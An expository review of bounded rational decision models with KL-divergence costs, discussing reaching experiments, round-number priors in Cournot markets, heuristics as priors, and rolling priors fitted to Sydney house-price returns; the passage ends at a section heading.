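Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, varied the prior as well as the time limit. Ten subjects moved a robotic handle towards one of four overlapping targets 15 cm away. They had to start moving within a reaction-time limit, and the movement ended 300 milliseconds later. One limit was 300 milliseconds for everyone, and the other was between 190 and 220 milliseconds, depending on the subject. In some blocks the four targets were equally likely, and in others the leftmost or the rightmost target came up most often. A hit had a utility of 1 and a miss had a utility of 0.

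The policy here is the distribution of movement directions for each target. Schach and colleagues measured its *policy complexity*, the mutual information between targets and movements. This equals the average KL divergence of the policy for each target from the subject's average policy. They found:

| Targets | Reaction-time limit | Mean reaction time | Policy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | Longer | 202 ms | 1.56 bits |
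| Equally likely | Shorter | 154 ms | 1.42 bits |
| One more likely | Longer | 189 ms | 1.09 bits |
| One more likely | Shorter | 155 ms | 1.01 bits |

When all targets were equally likely, shortening the time limit lowered both complexity and the hit rate. Making one target more likely lowered complexity much further without significantly changing the hit rate. The theory predicts this for an agent that shifts its prior towards the common target, because it then diverges less from the prior on most trials. Subjects also moved more precisely towards common targets than rare ones, so they had not simply kept the policy they used when all targets were equally likely.

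When the targets were equally likely, subjects achieved over 90% of the improvement in hit rate that an ideal agent could achieve with the same policy complexity. This calculation allowed for each subject's muscular imprecision, which Schach and colleagues measured in blocks with a single target. Subjects were less efficient when one target was more likely, possibly because they had not fully adapted to the new frequencies.

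These results support a trade-off between utility and divergence but provide little evidence about the intercept. Schach and colleagues compared hit rates with policy complexity and did not plot log-odds against utility. They also assumed that each subject's prior was the average of that subject's movements. Trials with almost no planning time would, in principle, reveal the prior directly, but people given too little time may fail to respond instead of moving at random. These subjects already had to repeat 18% of their trials because they started too late.

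There is also reason to expect the intercept to move in this experiment. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, calculate the best prior for a simulated agent facing many situations. At a high temperature, this prior covers only the actions that suit the most common situations. As the temperature falls, it spreads out to match how often each action is the right one. Schach's team announced the limit at the start of every block, so a well-adapted subject could have used a different prior for each limit. Mixing the durations unpredictably, as in the puzzle experiment, makes this adjustment much harder and gives a cleaner test.

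### Draws from the prior as a measure of effort

Both experiments limit time, whereas the model charges for KL divergence. The sampling procedure of Ortega and colleagues, in which the agent draws actions from its prior until it accepts one, suggests how the two might be related. In the running example, where the better action has a prior of 0.2, the search takes longer as the temperature falls:

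| T | Average number of draws | Log of that number | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Approaching 0 | 5.0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

In the low-temperature limit, the agent accepts only A. It draws A one time in five, so it needs five draws on average, and the KL divergence is log 5, the log of that average. At higher temperatures, the divergence is smaller. The average number of draws is p(A)/q(A), the factor by which the search raises the probability of the best action, so its log is the largest value of log(p/q) for any action. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over all the actions the agent takes, including those it now takes less often. The log of the average number of draws equals the KL divergence plus 1/T times the average utility lost by not always taking the best action. The divergence therefore rises with the average number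 of draws, but it is less than the log of that number unless the agent always takes the best action.

If every draw takes the same time, total time grows with the number of draws, not with its logarithm. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, instead set reaction time equal to a constant plus a multiple of the KL divergence. Their simulated agent moves around a grid and takes longest to decide near hazards and goals, where it departs furthest from its usual mix of actions. They have no human response times, but they cite Hick's law, the finding that people's reaction time rises roughly in proportion to the log of the number of options.

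The reaching data show that a single conversion rate from time to divergence doesn't always work. Under the shorter limit, subjects took about 155 milliseconds whether or not the targets were equally likely, but their policy complexity was 1.42 bits in one case and 1.01 in the other. At the rate of about 3 bits per second that Schach and colleagues estimated for equally likely targets, that 0.41-bit difference should have taken about 140 milliseconds. They argue that more time should always let subjects process more information within a given task, but that the rate depends on the task.

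### Splitting a decision into steps

How fast time grows with divergence depends on how the agent searches. An agent that draws whole colourings at random needs eight draws on average to find the solution of a puzzle. An agent that can settle the colour of one circle at a time needs only three binary decisions. KL divergence is the same either way. Starting from a uniform prior, going straight to one colouring in eight has a divergence of log 8, or 2.08, and each of the three binary decisions has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. This additivity also holds for uneven priors and for noisy choices. If the agent first chooses a group x and then an action y within it, then

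KL(whole decision) = KL(choice of x) + Σ p(x) KL(choice of y within x)

Many other measures of divergence lack this property. One example is the average of (p/q)² under q, minus 1, which is also zero when p equals q. Under this measure, going straight to one colouring in eight costs 7, but three binary decisions cost 1 each, or 3 in total. Gottwald and Braun prove that splitting a decision never raises the total cost under any *f-divergence*, which is a measure of the form Σ q(a) f(p(a)/q(a)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Splitting often lowers the total. They also prove that, among cost functions that rise whenever a policy becomes more concentrated relative to the prior, only KL divergence and its multiples leave the total unchanged when a decision is split.

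KL divergence leaves out some of the work of solving a puzzle. A person also has to look at the patches, remember them and move a finger, and may search in a clumsy order. Gottwald and Braun reply that KL divergence can be seen as the minimum cost of a decision, which no better way of dividing it up could reduce. They propose it as a baseline for judging real agents, and Schach's team used it that way in the reaching experiment. Their argument covers choosing one option from a uniform prior when the number of options is a power of two. If a binary decision costs one unit and splitting a decision into steps can't raise its total cost, this choice costs at least as many units as the number of binary decisions it contains. For the general case, they leave open when a cost function can be written as a multiple of the KL divergence plus a remainder that is never negative.

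Even a proven minimum cost would not make the choice formula correct. The agent chooses as the model predicts if the cost above that minimum is the same for every policy. But if some policies are harder to carry out than others with the same divergence, the agent will avoid them, and anyone fitting the model will mistake this for a low utility or a low prior probability. The time-limit experiments do little to settle this. Gottwald and Braun show that as T falls, the KL model's policy becomes more costly under every cost function in their class, so all of these functions are compatible with people staying closer to their priors when they have less time.

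Effort may also depend on how similar actions are to each other, which the whole class leaves out. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) makes this point about KL divergence. If a prior puts all its probability on one direction of movement, the divergence is infinite both for a policy that aims one degree to the side and for one that aims ninety degrees away. The paper proposes using the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This cost suits reaching, where neighbouring directions need similar movements, but it is harder to apply to the puzzles because someone first has to define a distance between colourings.

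## Round numbers in a market experiment: a heuristic written as a prior

Ortega and Stocker estimated each subject's prior from the same choices it was supposed to explain. A prior is easier to accept if psychologists already have reason to expect it, and people's preference for round numbers is a good candidate for such a prior. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated firms this preference and compared the firms' output with the quantities students chose in a laboratory market.

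They mainly wanted to improve *agent-based models*, in which economists simulate many interacting agents and study the overall result. Modellers usually write the agents' rules by hand, and critics object that the results depend on the modeller's judgement. Evans and Ganesh instead train their agents with reinforcement learning. If deciding carries no penalty, such agents end up close to the Nash equilibrium, which often predicts people's behaviour poorly. Evans and Ganesh therefore penalise agents for diverging from a prior policy, and give some agents a higher temperature T than others.

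All the agents share one neural network, which takes an agent's temperature as an input and returns that agent's policy. During training, the program draws temperatures from a normal distribution and sets negative draws to zero, so the mean and spread describe the whole population. The agents need these limits while they learn because the best reply to a fallible opponent differs from the best reply to a perfect one. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent should always play rock against someone who always plays scissors, but it won't learn this from opponents who mix the three moves equally.

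The training penalty only approximates the KL divergence. When an agent takes action a, the training formula applies a penalty of T p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), whereas the exact penalty would be T log(p(a)/q(a)). If an agent raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.4 at T = 1, the average penalty is less than 0.01 instead of 0.10. Evans and Ganesh treat their formula as an approximation, but their agents follow the choice formula only roughly, and their fitted temperatures are not comparable with those from other studies.

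### The Cournot market

In a *Cournot market*, firms decide at the same time how much of an identical good to produce, and total output determines the price. Evans and Ganesh used experiments that Fouraker and Siegel published in 1963. In these, 64 students played in markets of two firms (duopolies) and 66 in markets of three (triopolies). Each student chose a quantity, which had to be a whole number from 8 to 32. The price was 2.4 minus 0.04 times total output, and a firm's profit was the price times its own quantity.

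If a firm's rivals produce Q in total, its most profitable quantity is 30 − Q/2. Two firms are therefore in equilibrium when each produces 20, and three when each produces 15. These were the most common choices in the experiments, but they made up no more than about a fifth of the decisions.

Evans and Ganesh also used data from two other kinds of market. In a supply chain, two retailers each need 50 units, but their supplier has only 90 and divides them in proportion to what each retailer requests. In equilibrium both request the maximum of 100, but participants mostly requested between 60 and 80. In a *cobweb market*, producers predict the next price, and their predictions affect it. Prices in the experiment varied much more than they would with rational predictions.

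To test the model, Evans and Ganesh fitted the mean and spread of the temperatures on half the data, predicted the other half, swapped the halves, and repeated the procedure with five different splits. The root mean squared errors on the held-out data were:

| Market | Rational equilibrium | Standard learning | Learning with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Duopoly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
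| Triopoly | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cobweb | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All the scores in the last column come from agents with uniform priors, so they are evidence for costly deliberation and differences in skill but not for a preference for round numbers. A noisy model can also easily score best in this comparison, because the participants' choices were widely spread and the other two models mostly predict play at or near the equilibrium.

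In the duopoly, a firm that produces x earns 16 − 0.04(x − 20)² when its rival produces 20 on average. With a uniform prior, the choice formula gives a bell-shaped distribution around 20 that widens as T rises. If firms differ in skill, so that some have low temperatures and others high, the population's distribution has a taller peak and longer tails than any single bell curve. Evans and Ganesh's search over possible values never selected a mean or a spread of zero for the temperature, which suggests that both the cost of deciding and differences in skill matter. But the table has no column for agents who all share one positive temperature, so it doesn't show how much the differences contribute.

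### Extra weight on round numbers

A smooth bell-shaped distribution can't fully reproduce the participants' choices, because they chose some round numbers much more often than the numbers on either side. These were 15 and 25 in the duopolies and 20 in the triopolies. Evans and Ganesh attribute these peaks to a preference for round numbers that people bring to the task. When they gave the simulated duopolists a prior with extra weight on 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the model reproduced all the peaks. They acknowledge that they added this prior after seeing the data, and they leave it out of the scores for that reason.

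The choice formula shows how such a prior works. Suppose that T = 2 and the prior makes each of the five round numbers three times as likely as any other quantity. Because these numbers lie symmetrically around 20, the rival still produces 20 on average and the profit formula above still applies:

| Quantity | Expected profit | Probability, uniform prior | Probability, round-number prior |
|---|---|---|---|
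| 14 | 14.56 | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 15.00 | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| 16 | 15.36 | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 19 | 15.96 | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 16.00 | 8.1% | 17.3% |

A firm loses only 0.36 by producing 15 instead of 16, so a modest preference for 15 is enough to create a peak. The prior must favour 15 by a factor of more than exp(0.36/T), which is 1.2 at T = 2 and 4.2 at T = 0.25. If the prior favours 15 by a factor of three, the peak therefore disappears among the most skilled players.

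Some evidence from financial markets fits this pattern. According to Bloomfield, Chin and Craig (2024), institutions trade at whole-dollar prices much less often than individual investors do, presumably because they can process more financial information. The model predicts this difference if both groups have the same prior and institutions have a lower temperature. It would also predict the difference if institutions had a different prior, for instance because they use software that doesn't favor round numbers.

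The laboratory peaks have other possible explanations. In the duopoly, 15 is the quantity that maximises the two firms' joint profit, although Evans and Ganesh see no particular reason in the payoffs for people to favour it. If both firms produce 15, each earns 18, compared with 16 in equilibrium, so some students may have been trying to cooperate. In the triopoly, three firms producing 20 each drive the price to zero, and a student who cared more about beating the others than about profit would move towards that quantity. The equilibrium quantities are also multiples of five, so both the prior and the payoffs favour them. The peak at 25 is better evidence for the prior, because 25 has no special role in the duopoly. An experimenter could separate the explanations by changing the 2.4 in the price formula to 2.76. The duopoly equilibrium would then be 23 and the cooperative quantity about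 17, and payoffs could not easily explain any remaining peaks at 15, 20 and 25.

People may be rounding their answers rather than starting from a prior over actions. Guo and Stewart (2020) propose a model in which a person has a desired amount on a continuous scale but expresses it using a small set of prominent numbers. Both accounts produce peaks, but their predictions differ if the experimenter forbids 15. With a fixed prior, every other quantity's share grows in the same proportion, so the agent's share for 16 rises only from 4.2% to 4.7%. People who had rounded to 15 would move to nearby quantities or to the next-nearest round number.

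### Can a free prior fit anything?

The main objection to non-uniform priors is that they can fit any choices at all. Take any observed policy p, any utilities U and any temperature T, and set

q(a) ∝ p(a) exp( −U(a)/T )

When the choice formula multiplies this prior by exp(U(a)/T), the exponentials cancel and leave p, so the fit is perfect even if the utilities are wrong. This is why several combinations of prior and preference could explain the 40% share of A in the running example.

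A prior over the 25 possible quantities in the Cournot market has 24 free parameters, as many as the histogram of choices it must match. If the prior gives every multiple of five the same extra weight, it has only one free parameter, and reproducing several peaks with one parameter is an achievement. But the modeller also chooses which quantities count as round, and Evans and Ganesh made that choice after seeing where the peaks were.

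One reply is to take the prior from separate data. Converse and Dennis (2018), in *The role of “Prominent Numbers” in open numerical judgment*, define prominent numbers as the powers of ten, their doubles and their halves, which gives the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on. They argue that people who have to pick a number start from this set, and UVA McIntire's *Pick a Number, Not Just Any Number* describes the same preference among professional stock traders. Evans and Ganesh cite this research as support for their prior. But the only prominent numbers between 8 and 32 are 10 and 20, so a prior fixed in advance from this definition would have missed the peaks at 15 and 25. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* examines a public-goods game in which contributions peak at 5 and 10, among other numbers. Those contributions could be used to estimate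 a prior for the Cournot market.

Another reply is to test the model out of sample. Estimates of all 24 numbers from half of the duopolists would probably predict the other half well, because both halves played the same game. That would show that the pattern is stable but not that it comes from a prior. A better test would estimate the prior from the duopolies and use it to predict the triopolies, where the available quantities and the price formula are the same but the best quantity is different. Evans and Ganesh had the data for this test but did not report one.

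Changing the payoffs makes the test precise. Suppose that one person makes many choices under two sets of payoffs, and that the prior and the temperature stay the same. If a's lead over b in utility is D₁ under the first set and D₂ under the second, then

log( p₂(a)/p₂(b) ) − log( p₁(a)/p₁(b) ) = (D₂ − D₁)/T

The prior cancels out of the equation, so with 25 quantities, a single temperature has to account for 24 independent changes in the log-odds. The equation applies to individuals, but not to the pooled choices of people with different temperatures. Haile and colleagues similarly recommend holding the distribution of errors fixed across related games when testing quantal response models. They note that researchers usually fit a new amount of noise for each set of payoffs, which makes the test much weaker.

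Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number is a special case, and the evidence on it fits poorly with a fixed temperature T. If T stayed constant, a hundredfold increase in the stakes would remove almost all of the prior's influence. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes by that factor, to more than a month's income, in tasks that produce four well-known biases. With very high stakes, the 1,236 participants, all students in Nairobi, took 40% longer to respond but performed only slightly better or no better at all.

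A fixed cap on divergence would explain why the biases survive, but it would not easily explain why people spent longer thinking. Alternatively, the biases may not come from a prior over actions. Someone who misunderstands a probability problem doesn't know which answer is correct, even when the reward for it is larger. The Cournot market would be better for studying a prior over actions, because a student who knows the payoff rule can work out what each quantity would earn against a given rival output.

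### Is a heuristic a prior?

Evans and Ganesh suggest that a prior can encode heuristics as well as biases. A preference for round numbers is easy to encode this way because it favours the same actions in every situation. But most heuristics that psychologists study are procedures. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes each one as a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. A well-known example is *take-the-best*, which *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* illustrates with a person judging whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants. The person considers cues in order of *validity* (how often each points to the right answer) and stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities. If the best cue is whether a city is a regional capital, the person chooses Milan on that cue alone. Another heuristic,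 *tallying*, counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores differences in their validity.

A fixed preference for the left or right option can't represent take-the-best, because its answer depends on the cues. The prior would have to vary with the situation, which the model allows, but the model then assigns a penalty only to overruling the heuristic and none to applying it. The modeller also has to give the option the heuristic rejects some prior probability, or the agent could never overrule the heuristic.

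An agent can also learn such a prior. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to choose between options with several attributes, and penalised it for diverging from a second network that had to stay simple. The agent relied on a single attribute under conditions in which people do the same. With a lower penalty, it weighed the attributes more evenly, while the simple network still relied on one. The heuristic in this simulation is literally a prior policy, but one produced by optimisation.

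Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, derive heuristics from a different kind of prior. Their agent knows in advance which option each cue favours and learns from past comparisons how much weight to give each cue. Its prior for each weight is half of a bell curve that starts at zero and has width η. When η is very large, the data determine the weights and the agent performs a form of linear regression. When η is very small, all the weights shrink towards zero, and each has an average of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times η, whatever the data contain. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter for choosing between two options, so the agent in effect weights every cue equally, which is tallying.

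For take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use a prior that suppresses information about how the cues are correlated. In the limit, the agent judges each cue by its validity alone. It then follows the cue with the strongest signal, which reproduces take-the-best exactly. The same prior gives tallying if the agent counts the signals instead. The extreme prior thus explains why the agent ignores correlations, but its reliance on a single cue comes from a decision rule that Parpart and colleagues add separately.

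These priors are beliefs about the world, such as how well a football team's league position predicts its results. They are not distributions over actions, and the model includes no penalty for thinking. With enough experience, the data will outweigh any belief of finite strength, but they need not change a prior policy.

Parpart and colleagues used their models to dispute a claim by Gigerenzer and others that ignoring information can improve decisions even when thinking takes no effort. Heuristics sometimes predict better than regression. In one set of house prices, take-the-best was more accurate after 20 training cases, but regression was more accurate after 100. Across 20 datasets from the research on heuristics, however, a prior of intermediate strength always did best. They conclude that heuristics succeed because they resemble a suitable prior, and that it is better to give information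 less weight than to discard it. Gigerenzer could reply that the best strength depends on the environment, and that a person in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know what it is. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses heuristics because the intermediate models are too hard to compute.

Simon and Gigerenzer would reject the derivations for a more basic reason. Simon held that people follow a procedure until its results stop being good enough, and he objected when economists used his term "bounded rationality" for optimisation with an added cost of thinking. Gigerenzer's *adaptive toolbox*, the collection of heuristics he attributes to the mind, has no general optimiser behind it. On this view, showing that a heuristic solves some optimisation problem does little to explain why people use it. Several different problems also lead to the same heuristic, which doesn't help the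 case for the derivations. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), for example, derives take-the-best from the best strategy for an agent that is uncertain how precise its information is.

The KL model is partly compatible with Simon's position, because it takes the prior policy as given, and that prior can be a heuristic that no one ever optimised. It conflicts with his position in assuming that people then depart from the heuristic by exactly the optimal amount.

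*From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun, 2022) tested several of these ideas on people. Sixteen participants sorted panels of symbols into two classes using three features, one of which was useless, and had 1, 3 or 5 seconds to decide. With more time, they used both informative features, but with 1 second they relied almost entirely on the better one, much as someone using take-the-best would.

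A model with a single information cost on the choice of class failed to reproduce this change. Raising its temperature weakened the influence of both informative features, whereas people had dropped one and kept the other. Parpart and colleagues' model also failed, because its prior suppresses correlations between features and these features were uncorrelated. The most successful model put a separate information cost on perceiving each feature, so that under pressure it was best to attend only to the most useful one. It predicted held-out choices better than the other models, though its advantage over the single-cost model was small (p = 0.028). Participants with 1 second were right only 52% of the time, so their choices reveal little about any strategy they used. If the result holds up, people in this task came to rely on one cue because they economised on what they looked at, not because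 they fell back on a ready-made heuristic as their prior over actions.

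## Sydney house prices: past performance carried forward as a prior

A modeller can take the prior from what agents did before instead of writing a heuristic into it by hand. A homeowner who did well by selling last year may start this year inclined to sell again, whether or not selling is still profitable. *Past-performance bias* means favouring actions that did well before more than their likely returns now justify. Evans and Prokopenko looked for something like it in the Greater Sydney housing market between 2006 and 2019. They had no record of individual decisions, so they inferred how people were buying and selling from the spread of quarterly growth rates in each area's median price, grouped by year.

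### Inferring choices from returns

They used *quantal response statistical equilibrium* (QRSE), which Ellis Scharfenaker and Duncan Foley introduced in 2017 to explain why firms' profit rates cluster around an average. Agents in QRSE respond to a market outcome, such as a return, rather than to particular opponents as in a quantal response equilibrium. Their responses in turn change the outcome.

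Suppose that prices in an area grow at rate x, and that agents regard μ as the normal rate. Evans and Prokopenko set the utility of selling there at x − μ and the utility of buying at −(x − μ), so agents lean towards selling where growth is unusually fast. With a prior policy q, the choice formula gives

log( p(sell|x)/p(buy|x) ) = log( q(sell)/q(buy) ) + 2(x − μ)/T

The original QRSE has a uniform prior, so the first term on the right is zero. Evans and Prokopenko extended the model by letting the prior vary.

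The feedback comes from Adam Smith's account of competition, in which capital moves into profitable trades and so lowers their profits. In housing, selling slows price growth and buying speeds it up. Suppose half of all areas grow at 4% and half at 0%, with μ at 2%, T at 0.02 and a uniform prior. Agents then sell at an average growth rate of 3.5% and buy at an average of 0.5%. If their trades pull the two growth rates to 3% and 1%, these averages become about 2.5% and 1.5%. Stronger feedback thus narrows the gap between the average returns at which agents sell and buy. QRSE therefore caps this gap with a constraint that weights each average by how often agents take that action.

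Many distributions of returns satisfy such a cap. QRSE selects the one with the greatest entropy, on the principle that an observer should assume nothing beyond the stated constraints. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) presents the method as an example of combining theoretical constraints of this kind with direct observations. The resulting density of returns is

f(x) ∝ exp( H(x) − γx − ρx[ p(sell|x) − p(buy|x) ] )

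where H(x) is the entropy of the choice between buying and selling at return x. The average return comes from the data, which leaves four parameters to fit for each year:

- *T*, the temperature, sets how weakly choices respond to returns.
- *μ* is the return that agents treat as normal, which Evans and Prokopenko interpret as their expectation.
- *ρ* is the strength of the feedback. At zero, buying and selling have no effect on returns.
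- *γ* skews the distribution, which allows for agents whose expectations differ from the actual average.

The temperature T affects the shape of the peak in the distribution of returns. Scharfenaker (2019), in *Implications of Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium*, shows that when agents' expectations are correct and T approaches zero, returns follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp point at the centre. When T and the feedback are both very large, returns follow a normal distribution, which has a rounded top. An analyst who sees only returns therefore estimates people's attentiveness largely from how rounded the histogram's peak is. Other things can also round the peak, such as differences between areas in their normal growth rates.

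Every completed sale has one buyer and one seller, so the inferred 70% frequency of selling can't come from counting transactions. It makes more sense as a typical participant's inclination to sell rather than buy.

### Five priors and what a rolling prior does

Evans and Prokopenko fitted each year's returns under five priors. The uniform prior gives buying and selling a probability of 1/2 each. The "previous" prior uses the overall frequencies of buying and selling inferred for the year before, and the "mean" prior averages the frequencies of all earlier years. Both start from a uniform prior in 2006. The other two, included mainly for illustration, are the same every year: one gives buying a probability of 99%, and the other gives selling 99%.

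A prior that copies the last period's policy is a *rolling prior*. It is easiest to understand when each period has a single known utility for each action. The choice formula then gives

p_t(a) ∝ p_(t−1)(a) exp( U_t(a)/T )

The same formula holds for p_(t−1), so we can substitute it in, and keep doing so back to the first period:

p_t(a) ∝ p_0(a) exp( [U_1(a) + U_2(a) + … + U_t(a)]/T )

The agent weighs each action by the sum of all the payoffs that action has produced. Older payoffs are not discounted, so a payoff from the first period counts as much as the latest one.

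Suppose that T = 1, the agent starts from even odds, and action A pays 1 more than action B for five periods and then 1 less for the next six. An agent with a fixed uniform prior responds only to the current payoffs:

| Period | A's lead in payoff | Odds on A, rolling prior | Probability of A, rolling prior | Probability of A, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 73% |
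| 5 | 1 | 148 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 6 | −1 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 27% |
| 8 | −1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 10 | −1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 27% |
| 11 | −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% | 27% |

It takes five bad periods to cancel five good ones, whatever the temperature. At T = 2 the odds only reach 12 to 1, but each bad period also does half as much to reduce them.

If B always pays 0, the agent with the rolling prior earns 4.5 over the first five periods, before deducting the cost of divergence, and the agent with the uniform prior earns 3.7. Over the next five, after the run ends, the first agent loses 4.0 and the second loses 1.3.

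The same formula is a well-known learning method called *exponential weights*, in which a player takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its cumulative payoff. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) describes it as the archetypal way of avoiding regret, which is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight and what the player earned. In continuous time, the method keeps regret below a fixed bound however long play lasts. Summing past payoffs is a good policy for a player who has no other guide to which action is best, but it biases the agent in the table, who already knows the current payoffs and learns nothing from the old ones.

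An observer can't tell from choices alone whether an agent faces a penalty for changing its policy or has a good memory for payoffs. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) shows, for a reinforcement-learning algorithm, that penalising KL divergence from the latest policy selects the same new policy as rewarding entropy and adding up all the earlier estimates of each action's value. An agent with a rolling prior therefore also fits the ordinary entropy model, with summed payoffs in place of current ones.

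### Copying choices and favouring winners

In the Sydney model, the summed-payoff formula is only approximate, because returns differ between areas and the prior for the next year is the average of the choice probabilities across all of them. If selling leads by 3 in half of the areas and buying leads by 1 in the other half, selling leads by 1 on average. At T = 1, starting from a uniform prior, agents sell with probability 95% in the first half and 27% in the second. The average is 61%, or odds of 1.6 to 1, whereas a lead of 1 everywhere would give odds of 2.7 to 1. Averaging the probabilities reduces the effect of past payoffs on the prior, because a very large lead in some areas can't raise the probability there above 100%. Evans and Prokopenko also fitted a new temperature and a new μ each year, so leads from different years are not on the same scale.

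A rolling prior carries forward an agent's past choices, whether or not those choices did well. If options A and B have always been equally good and the agent's initial prior put 0.8 on B, it will still choose B 80% of the time after a hundred periods. An agent that favoured whichever option had done better would have no reason to prefer B. Psychologists use "perseveration" for the tendency to repeat earlier actions regardless of the reward they brought. Perseveration and favouring past success look alike only when past choices closely followed past payoffs. Comparing people who saw the same payoffs but chose differently can separate the two.

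In this model, fast price growth raises the utility of selling, so the prior carried forward from a good year favours selling. People who had learned from a boom that houses are a good investment would presumably want to buy. Evans and Prokopenko conclude that agents in a strong market became too optimistic because of past performance, but they base this on the fitted expectation μ, not on a prior that favours buying.

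Whether such optimism would be a mistake depends on how well past growth predicts future growth. Kuchler, Piazzesi and Stroebel (2023), in *Housing market expectations*, review surveys in which people base their forecasts on recent price changes. House-price growth tends to persist, so some extrapolation is justified, but recent research suggests that people extrapolate too little when forecasting the near future and too much for the distant future. A family that buys after a good year may therefore expect too little growth if it plans to sell soon, and too much if it plans to stay.

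### How well the priors fit

Evans and Prokopenko scored each fit by the share of the variation in returns that it explained. The table covers the four years in which the uniform and previous priors differed by more than one percentage point, and the two (2012 and 2015) in which an extreme prior did worst:

| Year | Uniform | Previous | Mean | Extreme buy | Extreme sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
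| 2008 | 95% | 78% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2012 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 6% | 8% |
| 2014 | 98% | 74% | 98% | 71% | 98% |
| 2015 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 10% | 71% |
| 2016 | 84% | 95% | 86% | 70% | 95% |
| 2018 | 88% | 85% | 85% | 82% | 91% |

Over all 14 years, the rolling prior, which carries forward the previous year's behaviour, beat the uniform prior once, tied with it nine times and lost four times. Its average score was 91%, against 93% for the uniform prior. The win came in 2016, when growth slowed sharply after the 2015 peak and the rolling prior explained much more than the uniform one. A fixed 99% prior on selling did just as well that year. Evans and Prokopenko had conjectured that non-uniform priors would do better in crises and reversals, and they cite 2016 as evidence. But the rolling prior did much worse than the uniform one in 2008, when average returns were the lowest in the data,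 and again in 2014.

Evans and Prokopenko state that their aim was to compare how agents would behave under different priors, not to find the best one. They report that the scores generally differed little. They explain that the extreme priors failed badly in 2012 because the fitting procedure couldn't find a temperature that let agents depart far enough from the prior.

### A prior or an expectation?

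With only two actions, all five priors should be able to fit equally well. In the log-odds formula, the prior and μ both shift the intercept, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. An agent with prior q and expectation μ makes exactly the same choices at every return as an agent with a uniform prior and the expectation

μ* = μ − (T/2) log( q(sell)/q(buy) )

At T = 0.02, for example, someone who starts 80% inclined to sell and regards 3.4% as normal growth behaves the same as someone with no initial inclination who regards 2.0% as normal. Evans and Prokopenko point out this equivalence. It is a simple case of the general problem that a free prior can fit anything, since even when the prior is fixed in advance, the growth rate regarded as normal can be adjusted to cancel its effect.

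The equivalence extends to the distribution of returns. The density f(x) depends on the prior only through the choice probabilities p(sell|x) and p(buy|x). The entropy H(x) measures the spread of these probabilities, not their divergence from the prior. Two agents with the same choice probabilities therefore generate the same distribution of returns, given the same ρ and γ. We can convert the 95% fit for 2016 under last year's prior into a fit with a uniform prior by changing μ, without changing its score. Unless the procedure restricted the range of μ, the search that returned 84% for the uniform prior missed a better solution. Evans and Prokopenko acknowledge that a prior can help or harm the search by giving it a different starting point. The differences in the table, including the one for 2016, probably measure only this effect.

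The fits for 2014 show how much the choice of prior can change the interpretation. The uniform prior and the extreme-sell prior both explained 98% of the variation, with the same likelihood. Under the extreme-sell prior, the fitted μ was 10% growth in a single quarter, well outside the range of about −2.5% to 2.5% that Evans and Prokopenko report as typical. They explain that μ has to shift a lot to offset an extreme prior. We therefore can't tell from the returns whether agents expected 10% growth and were strongly inclined to sell, or expected less growth and had no such inclination.

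Milder priors have the same effect on a smaller scale. From 2013 to 2015 the fitted expectations were higher under the previous prior than under the uniform one. Evans and Prokopenko take this as a sign that agents were building on earlier years of growth. But when last year's choices favour selling, μ must rise to reproduce the same behaviour, even if nobody has become more optimistic. Evans and Prokopenko also note that the previous prior gave a negative expectation in 2008, which matched the fall in prices, but 2008 was one of the two years in which this prior fitted the returns much worse than the uniform one.

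Evans and Prokopenko defend the separation by arguing that the prior is known before fitting starts, whereas μ is a result of the fit. This would be a good answer if they had observed the previous year's frequencies of buying and selling, but they inferred them from that year's returns, using the same model and a prior inferred from the year before. A poor fit in one year can therefore distort the prior for the next.

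They also consider adding a third action, holding, with a utility of zero. If the prior is 60% on holding and 20% each on buying and selling, and T = 0.02, holding is the most likely action whenever growth is within 2.2 percentage points of μ. Under a uniform prior, holding is never the most likely action. A prior that favors holding seems realistic, since most owners neither buy nor sell a house in a given year. Changing μ alone can't reproduce its effect, but Keith Blackwell had already obtained separate thresholds for buying and selling by adding a second shift parameter to the utilities, so there would again be another explanation besides the prior.

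### Temperature in a boom and a reversal

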